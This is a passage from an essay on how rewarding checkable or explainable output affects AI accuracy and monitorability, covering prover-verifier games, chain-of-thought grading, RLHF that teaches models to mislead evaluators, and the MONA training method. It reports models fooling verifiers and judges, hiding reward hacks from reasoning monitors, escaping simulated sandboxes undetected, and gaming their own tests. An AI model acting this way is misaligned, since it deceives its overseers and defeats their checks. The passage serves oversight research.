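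The prover also had no private scratch space. The verifier graded the same text in which the prover worked out its answer, so any false start or second attempt could lower the score. Kirchner and colleagues list this as a limitation and say their estimate "may be overly pessimistic", because using one model to find the answer and another to write it up might reduce or remove the loss in accuracy.

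The correctness-only model might also have been a tougher comparison than necessary. An earlier version was less accurate but easier to read, and comparing the checkable prover with it would have shown a smaller accuracy gap. The team knew of no principled way to decide when to stop training.

It is harder to tell which way the choice of problems biased the result. Grade-school problems are easy and have fairly standard solutions, and the starting model had already seen human-written mathematics, including some of the dataset's training problems. So there is usually a clear method that works. On more difficult problems, the most reliable method may be much harder for a small verifier to follow, which would make the tax larger. With only one dataset, the 20-point gap is best read as showing that the tax can be large, not as an estimate for other tasks.

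### Another answer or another method

Each of these problems has one correct answer, but a prover can reach it in many ways. Switching from an obscure correct method to a clear correct one helps the reader without changing the prover's accuracy. Accuracy falls only when the final answer changes from right to wrong, which can happen for two different reasons.

The prover may choose a wrong answer because it is easier to defend than the right one. Training on the verifier's score alone produced clear cases of this. The prover became more and more convincing, and eventually more than 80% of its answers were wrong in rounds where the verifier had a weakness to exploit.

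Alternatively, the prover may choose a clearer method that makes more mistakes. Recall the compressed method that solves 80% of problems and has half of its correct solutions accepted, and the textbook method that solves 70% and has 90% accepted. Suppose the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, and that accepted solutions score 0.5 and all others −0.5. If the prover uses each method half the time, the average score is close to zero, and the expected rewards are approximately:

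| Reward | Compressed method | Textbook method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Signed relative | −0.40 | −0.06 |
| Correctness-gated | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| Verifier score alone | −0.10 | 0.13 |

All three rewards that use the verifier favour the textbook method, and the signed relative reward favours it most strongly. Recovering the lost accuracy would require the verifier to accept more of the correct solutions that use the compressed method. Better soundness alone would not be enough, since the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

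Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The model trained for correctness learned to solve each problem in several ways, which plausibly helped it catch mistakes. A prover that writes one clean derivation loses that check, so its wrong answers would be accidental results of the change in method.

The averages of 60% and 80% are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a further test could. A researcher would take the problems that only the correctness-trained model got right, give the checkable prover the right answer, and ask it to write the most convincing solution it can. If the verifier scores that solution below the prover's original wrong one, the reward favoured the wrong answer. If the verifier scores it higher, the prover would have received a higher reward for the right answer but failed to find it.

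### Later measurements

Kim and Lee repeated the original training method with much smaller models, a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Before training, the prover solved 9.6% of a similar set of grade-school problems. Training for correctness alone raised this to 57.0%, but training for correct and checkable solutions raised it to only 22.3%. As in the original study, the helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall within each round.

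This is stronger evidence that the tax exists than of how large it is. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores to speed up training, and also used different learning algorithms. They stopped training in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, probably well outside the range of relative sizes that had worked best before.

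In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning that other models could continue. They cut off a model's reasoning at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length, and gave each partial version to three "listener" models. The original model earned a point whenever a listener finished the reasoning and reached the same answer, even if that answer was wrong. They trained two models on 1,250 questions and tested them on four sets of logic and reasoning problems.

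With this reward alone, average accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for the other, probably because a model can also earn the reward by switching to the answer the listeners would have reached anyway. With a correctness reward added to the same total, both models were still less accurate than before training and became slightly less likely to report when a hint had changed their answer. Training on the correct answers in a separate step recovered most of the accuracy that correctness-only training had achieved.

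In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) replaced the sneaky prover with a critic. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. One model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and in some runs it also played the critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. A weaker, fixed judge decided whether the answer was correct. Unlike the provers in the original experiment, the model could reason privately before writing, and the judge received only the final text. The reward depended on the correct answers only in a comparison run.

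The accuracies from these experiments are:

| Experiment | Correctness reward | Reward involving a checker or listeners | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | about 80% | about 60% | about 20 |
| Repeat with smaller models | 57.0% | 22.3% | 34.7 |
| Listeners plus correctness, Qwen3-14B | 54.0% | 49.8% | 4.2 |
| Listeners plus correctness, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 54.6% | 50.6% | 4.0 |
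| Judge alone, peak accuracy | 77.3% | 72.6% | 4.7 |
| Judge and critic, peak accuracy | 77.3% | 74.7% | 2.6 |

The listener figures are averages over the four problem sets. The gaps are not directly comparable, because in the last two rows the model lost accuracy partly from being rewarded by a fallible judge who did not know the answers. That would produce a gap even if legibility didn't matter. But the gaps vary enough that making answers checkable is unlikely to lower accuracy by 20 points in every case.

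The table gives mixed support to the idea that a private scratch space would solve the problem. The model with the smallest gap had one, but models in the listener experiments lost only about 4 points even though their reasoning itself was graded. This may be because they had already been trained to reason and received a fairly small amount of further training.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check by requiring short, numbered steps. This lowered peak accuracy compared with using the judge alone, and accuracy then fell faster, even though the rule applied only to the final text and the model could still reason privately. They speculate that following the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

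With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The model may have learned these tricks so easily because they work on many problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak, but only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic overwhelmed the judge with long objections and accuracy collapsed.

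Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that they keep only the first solution when they deploy the model. The critic may even lie, as long as its attacks lead to better solutions. They acknowledge that this is demanding, because the model has to write a solution that survives an objection it hasn't seen. A correct solution that is easy to attack loses reward, much as unconvincing correct solutions did in the original game.

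Rewarding a model for being convincing can also move it towards the right answer. Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong final answers and then trained it with the usual reward from the judge. At first it followed the instruction, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, with a peak accuracy similar to that of a model without the instruction. The judge never saw the correct answers, but correct solutions were easier to defend and so earned more reward, which led the model to change its answers.

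## What happens when written reasoning is graded for how it reads?

Kirchner and colleagues' provers wrote their solutions for a verifier to read. A model writes its chain of thought to reach an answer, but developers have still graded it, sometimes for its form, such as its language, and sometimes for its apparent content, such as whether it looks harmless.

### Reasoning in one language

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model called R1-Zero, which it trained with one reward for correct answers and another for marking off the reasoning from the answer. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

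words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added this share directly to the rest of the reward. The score does not depend on what the words mean, so a chain of thought entirely in English gets the full score whether it contains a proof, a guess or a plan to cheat.

To test the reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but its language stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores comparable and coding scores slightly lower. DeepSeek plots the drop in coding scores but doesn't give a figure for it, and the test model was only about a hundredth the size of R1. The company kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

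The loss of accuracy could have been much larger. If a correct answer earns 1 point, raising the share of words in the target language from 80% to 100% adds as much reward as 20 percentage points of accuracy. The model would increase its total reward by making that change even if it lost any amount of accuracy smaller than that. The small loss therefore suggests that the model could do nearly the same work in one language.

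DeepSeek's training method may also have protected accuracy, because the pressure to stay in one language is greatest on questions where the attempts don't differ in correctness. The method takes 16 attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. When some attempts are right and others wrong, correctness accounts for nearly all of the spread, so language hardly matters. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, only language separates them, and the division magnifies small differences. If eight of those attempts are entirely in the target language and the other eight are 98% in it, the first eight score +1 and the others −1, the same scores that right and wrong answers would get on a question with eight of each.

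### What a monitor could still predict

DeepSeek's ablation measured task scores but not whether the reasoning still accurately reflected what the model was doing. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model under several incentives and measured whether a monitor that read its reasoning could predict a key hidden variable. For example, in a task about tracking a coin through a series of flips, this variable might be which side is up halfway through.

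The comparison of incentives controlled for accuracy. Otherwise, a model that had only become better at the task might have looked easier to monitor, because its reasoning contained fewer mistakes that could mislead the monitor.

| Training incentive | Effect on the monitor's predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalty for long reasoning | No consistent effect |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | No consistent effect |
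| Penalty when the monitor predicts correctly | Worse |
| Reward for being easy to monitor | No reliable improvement |

A finding of "no consistent effect" leaves open the possibility that a length penalty could help in one setting and do damage in another. The last two results suggest that it is easier to make reasoning less informative than more informative, at least when the reward depends on a monitor. Anwar and colleagues report better results when they use no monitor and reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output.

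### Predicting which grades do damage

A 2026 framework can be used to predict these effects before training. It splits the total reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the work the model does to reach its answer, while the chain-of-thought reward shapes the words it writes. The effects depend on whether the same text can satisfy both.

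| Relation between the rewards | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the work that the output reward requires | A length limit too tight for the steps | Harmful |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the work accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model do work that improves the output | A reward for sound steps and a penalty for flawed ones | Helpful |

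Researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a coin through a sequence of flips and reported its final state. In the other, it wrote code that contained a backdoor. They trained models on different pairs of rewards and measured whether a monitor could still find the relevant reasoning. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. With a conflicting length penalty, for example, the model tracked the coin in abbreviations too ambiguous for a reader to interpret.

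Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, because the models had a strong tendency to write out what they were doing. In some earlier experiments, training may have been too short or too weak to overcome this tendency, which could explain why they found no damage from rewards that should have caused it.

The framework can also explain MacDermott and colleagues' mixed results on length penalties. A length penalty is orthogonal if the model can state every necessary step briefly, and in conflict if it can't. Whether the penalty does damage depends on how many steps the task needs and how severe the penalty is.

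By this classification, DeepSeek's language reward should not make the model's reasoning harder to monitor, since a model can describe any strategy in English. The slight drop in coding performance does not contradict this, because the framework predicts whether the text will still describe the model's work, not how well the model will do it. Mixing languages might have been slightly more efficient for code even though English was just as informative.

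The evidence that a reading-based reward can help is weaker than the evidence that it can do damage. In the two test tasks, aligned rewards kept monitorability high, but the models' reasoning was already informative, so it had little room to improve. An aligned reward also changes the action, which is a kind of replacement most designers would welcome. If a grader rewards valid steps in a proof, for example, the model has to find valid steps, and it then gets more answers right.

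Penalising visible signs of misconduct can remove the signs without stopping the misconduct. Whether a penalty conflicts with the task reward depends on the task. When honest work earns the most task reward, a model can avoid a penalty for reasoning about cheating without losing any of that reward. The penalty conflicts with the task reward when a flaw in the tests lets cheating earn more.

To classify a reward, a designer therefore has to know which behaviour the task reward favours, but a designer who knew about the flaw in the tests would probably fix it. The class can also change during training, because a penalty may be harmless for thousands of steps and start to conflict with the task reward once the model finds the flaw. The researchers avoided this difficulty in the two test tasks because they knew in advance what work each output reward required.

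### How far the grade reaches the action

A grade on reasoning can change the action only as far as the action depends on the reasoning, apart from any side effects of shared weights. In the earlier coding example, the model succeeded 90% of the time after careful reasoning and 20% after looking for a shortcut, so raising the share of careful reasoning from a quarter to three quarters gained 35 percentage points. In general,

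change in success rate = change in share of careful reasoning × gap between the two success rates.

Suppose a stronger model can work out most of the solution without writing it down, so it succeeds 90% of the time after careful reasoning and 80% of the time after the other kind. The same change in its reasoning raises its success rate by only 5 points, from 82.5% to 87.5%, although a grader would see the same improvement in both models' text.

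Whether a model depends on writing out its work also matters when the rewards conflict. A model that has to write out its work must give up some of the bonus or some of the task reward, and it changes its action once the weight on the bonus passes the switching weight. If a model can do the work without writing it out, it can keep both. A reward on the reasoning then has less effect on the action, and the reasoning becomes a worse guide to the action.

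Grading only a model's final summary can still affect its reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on a helpfulness score from another model, which assessed only the summary to minimize interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek still found that too much training on this score raised the reward while performance on competitive programming fell. It therefore used scores of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

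Developers also select reasoning without using a reward. Many first train a model to imitate worked examples, and remove those whose reasoning reads badly. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of models whose weights anyone can download, found this filtering in several of them. Qwen3's developers, for example, removed reasoning that showed signs of guesswork, contradicted the final answer or was incomprehensible. Each deletion removes the answer along with the reasoning, so the filter can also change which methods the model learns. If awkward but effective methods tend to produce unreadable reasoning, fewer of them remain in the training data.

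The review raises a related concern about filtering training data for bad intentions. If the data contains cheating that the developer has not noticed, a filter that removes only the examples with suspicious reasoning leaves in the cheating that comes with innocent-looking reasoning, and the model learns from it.

### Models that need less written reasoning

Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues measured this with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the horizon without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

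A more recent result is well above that trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested only solved problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Going from 6 to 40 minutes takes 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years at the rate Ward and colleagues found. The two estimates use different questions, so the comparison is rough.

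Models can get better at reasoning without a chain of thought even if nobody grades their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, which means better text prediction, reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures. Developers want lower perplexity for its own sake, so the trend is likely to continue even if they never reward a model for how its reasoning reads.

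Models also differ in how well they can control the text of their reasoning, and a model with more control can satisfy a grader by changing the text alone. A test suite that OpenAI released earlier in 2026 measures whether a model can follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. When the rule applied to their final output, the same models succeeded 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

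OpenAI described reasoning at that time as generally easy to monitor. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this kind of control. It calls control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models do this without being told to. The report concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

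Monitoring only a model's actions, without its reasoning, is also becoming less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

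### What developers disclose about grading

Developers of downloadable models have been fairly open about their training, though often not on this point. The review of their practices covers models from 2025:

| Model | Pressure on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language reward, examples filtered for readability, and a safety score that covered the reasoning |
| MiniMax-M1 | Heavy training against a reward model that read the reasoning |
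| Kimi K2 | Severe length penalty, which left at most a paragraph of reasoning |
| Qwen3 | Filtered examples; unclear whether later scores covered the reasoning |
| GLM-4.5 and Llama Nemotron | Unclear |

MiniMax's reward model gave higher scores to longer reasoning, much as human raters can favour persuasive answers. The policy model learned to write at greater length, and the developers had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly during training.

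OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed doing so by accident. In some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, the models that score transcripts for training could read the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that Anthropic also accidentally graded reasoning when training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

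How much reassurance this offers depends on the measure. One measure, used in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score covers only the kinds of misbehaviour in the test set. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test sets and the code for the measure, so other developers can calculate the score for their own models.

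Reports on monitorability may become routine. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate monitorability and publish the results. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, developers file these results with the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones.

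A more worrying result about grading comes from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The card describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

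If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have shown a modest drop in hacking when hacking had increased. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the earlier drop in mentions.

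## Do human judges reward better choices or better justifications?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training. The designer adds no separate bonus for explanations, but raters end up rewarding both the answer and the argument for it, because people who cannot easily tell whether an answer is right tend to go by how convincing it looks.

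Rewarding explainability can raise human judges' approval in three ways. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right. The model may switch from B to A, keep answering B but argue for it better, or switch from A to B because B is easier to argue for.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of about 34 tests.

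Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming tasks, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

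The main study then had human evaluators judge outputs for 250 problems per task, from both before and after training. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
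| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last row shows the false-positive rate, which rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points (the paper's abstract writes these as percentages). In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs. They put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

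Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One program from after training passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. Its counterpart from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

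### What the measurements can separate

Correctness barely changed, so the higher approval did not come from more right answers. The false-positive rate is more informative because it covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and the rise of about 24 points comes from more convincing arguments for that answer. As in revelation, the answer stays the same, but an argument with invented evidence does not show where the answer came from.

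The study cannot show whether the model also switched to answers that were easier to defend. If it had moved from right to wrong on 10 questions in 100 and from wrong to right on another 10, its accuracy would have stayed the same. The researchers included 50 problems per task on which correctness had changed, but the published averages combine them with the rest. Explaining the switches would require more than a count of them. It would also take the kind of test suggested for the checkable prover, which compares how well the model can argue for each answer.

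The results for programs are harder to interpret. Two wrong programs may use different methods, or the same method with one written less readably, and the false-positive rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The evaluator also inspects the program itself, so there is no separate argument to improve.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. When judging answers to questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because they found the arguments unconvincing. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have picked the less accurate one.

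### A judge that had not read the story

Later work casts doubt on how far the question-answering result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the model received it. About 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward the right answer only by chance. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

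The researchers then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the story. However, accuracy in that run no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on other details of the setup.

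Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations, so people might still have approved more of the remaining wrong answers. The programming result is also less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect.

In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers argue that a judge that cannot see the passage is realistic, because people with limited time cannot check long documents. They add that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts off long inputs. The first point is a fair defence of the reward model, but it does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The original paper also did not mention this truncation.

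The two versions of the experiment show that whether correct answers are easier to defend depends on what the judge can check. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, correct solutions were easier to defend even to a judge without the answers. A correct answer about a story has no such advantage if the judge has never seen the story.

### Agreement, style and persuasion

A well-informed judge may still prefer some answers for the wrong reasons. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. The reward can change the answer itself, because the judge accepts some answers more readily than others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o.

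Chandna and colleagues accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead people and that this has happened in deployed systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they distinguish from hired annotators' ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises a milder effect, describing RLHF mainly as a change in style, which alone would not change the answer.

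Studies of persuasion show that convincing arguments are not always accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), raters judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use plenty of information, but it lowered the share of accurate claims among the most persuasive models. Training some of the models to imitate examples raised accuracy by 4.89 points with no detectable change in persuasiveness, so the two can also change separately.

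In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers assigned people and language models true or false positions to argue. Those with false positions made more false and misleading statements, while those with true positions used more mathematics and general principles. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so a judge with help checking individual facts would usually have had a false statement to catch. However, raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Because the researchers assigned the positions, the experiment does not show which side a persuader would choose.

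### Choosing what is easy to defend

A researcher can test whether justification changes a choice by making one option easier to defend without making it better. Simonson (1989) did this in *Choice Based on Reasons* with 372 students in marketing courses.

In one problem, students chose between a six-pack of beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and one at $2.80 with a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third beer at $3.10 with a rating of 75, which is worse than the $2.80 beer because it costs more for the same quality. This comparison gives students a reason to pick the $2.80 beer, even though the third beer adds no information about the first two. Other students saw a third beer that favored the $1.90 one in the same way. An option's gain from such a comparison is called the attraction effect.

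Simonson told half of the experiment's two conditions different things about who would see their choices. In one, a booklet would list the choices by name, the class would evaluate them, and students might have to justify them. In the other, the choices would stay confidential. The share choosing the $2.80 beer was:

| Third beer | Confidential | Expecting to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the $2.80 beer look good | 67% | 87% |
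| Makes the $1.90 beer look good | 57% | 53% |

The third beer shifted the choice by 10 points among students with confidential answers and by 34 points among those who expected to justify them. The attraction effect, averaged over two beers and two cars, was about 17 points larger when students expected to justify their choices. The formula for the switching weight would predict this, because the third beer leaves the task reward of the other two unchanged but raises the explanation bonus for one of them, and expecting to justify the choice increases the weight on that bonus.

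Options also gained an average of 17.5 points when they became the middle choice of three. Expecting to justify the choice added only 2.6 points to this gain, which was not statistically significant, although a pilot study with 147 students had found a significant difference. Simonson suggests that the instructions may have been less effective at some of the universities.

Another 100 students predicted how the class would react to each choice. They expected that an option clearly better than another would be easier to justify and would attract less criticism. They also expected a middle option to attract less criticism, but not to be easier to justify. Some called people who choose the middle "wishy washy". A reward based on approval could therefore favour an action that nobody objects to over one with a good justification.

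In another study, students thought aloud as they chose. One student, who was choosing a supermarket, had rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4. The student first picked the nearest shop, but switched to the one with the most variety after noticing that it beat a third shop on both distance and variety. Nobody had told these students that a class would evaluate them, so people may look for a defensible choice even when they only have to satisfy themselves.

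There is no correct beer, so these experiments show that justification changes choices but not that it makes them worse.

### When having to justify a choice helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or strengthens them. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, reported that accountable people can give better-calibrated probabilities and take contrary evidence more seriously, but can also become defensive, stick with failing investments, pay attention to uninformative cues and avoid risk.

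In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they said or did earlier. If they know what the audience thinks, they can just agree with it. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that accountability sometimes led advertising staff in a simulated meeting to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

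Not knowing the audience's preferences does not fully solve the problem. Simonson's students did not know their classmates' preferences. Those who expected to justify their choices spent longer on the questionnaire than those who did not (25.7 minutes against 23.0), but they were still more easily swayed by an option that nobody had a reason to choose.

A model in training is usually closer to an employee who knows the boss's opinions, because the same reward model scores it many times. Kirchner and colleagues train a new verifier each round, which loosely resembles using the unknown audience that Tetlock recommends, although a model's policy can change without any awareness of an audience.

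The size of the effect in people is a poor guide to its size in models. The students faced one mild threat of embarrassment. On a scale from 0 to 10, those in the justification group rated their chance of having to defend their choices at only 4.2, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group. Training applies pressure repeatedly, and a model trained only on approval has no separate task reward to counteract that pressure.

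The comparison also depends on whether one answer is easier to defend. In the thinking-aloud study, an easy justification mattered most to students who could not decide which option they preferred. The model that had not seen enough of the story also could not tell which answer was better, yet it gave the same letter nearly every time in the reruns. This is probably because a reward model without the story would accept a fluent argument for either answer, so it rewarded better arguments but not changing the answer.

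## When is a shift toward explainable actions what the designer wants?

The prover-verifier experiments had an answer key, so a drop in task reward meant more wrong answers. Most tasks have no answer key, and the task reward may score some actions too highly. An agent can then earn a high reward by finding those actions, so the designer may want it to give up some of its highest-scoring actions.

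*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method designed at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can recognise the actions involved as bad. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, such as covering a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught. Single-step reward hacking needs only one unwanted action.

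In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies that people know how to evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on oversight is aimed at widening that area, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to use strategies outside it.

### Foresight from the overseer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to pick the action a that maximises

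r(s,a) + V(s′)

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the situation that follows, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking for what it makes possible later. This is how agents discover long plans, including plans that nobody intended.

MONA replaces the second term, so the agent maximises

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Rewards from later steps never count towards an earlier one, so all the foresight in training comes from the overseer.

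Approval works much like an explanation bonus, because an action gets little reward if the overseer cannot see the point of it. The designer can also let the agent argue for its action before the overseer scores it, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a problem and then writes code. The overseer scores the tests, and the code's reward is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes. Hidden tests, which aren't used in training, measure whether the code works.

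| Agent's tests | Overseer's score | Code's reward | Total | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 10% |

Ordinary training compares the totals and favours the trivial tests. MONA compares only the overseer's scores when it trains the first step, so it favours the thorough tests. The agent earns 0.2 less measured reward, but its code passes six times as many hidden tests.

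Both agents receive the overseer's score, so adding approval to the reward is not enough to prevent the hack. The designer could give the overseer's score more weight, but in this example ordinary training favours thorough tests only once that weight exceeds 2, a threshold the designer can't calculate without knowing about the hack. Under MONA, the weight doesn't affect which tests are best.

### Three test environments

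Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In each of the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

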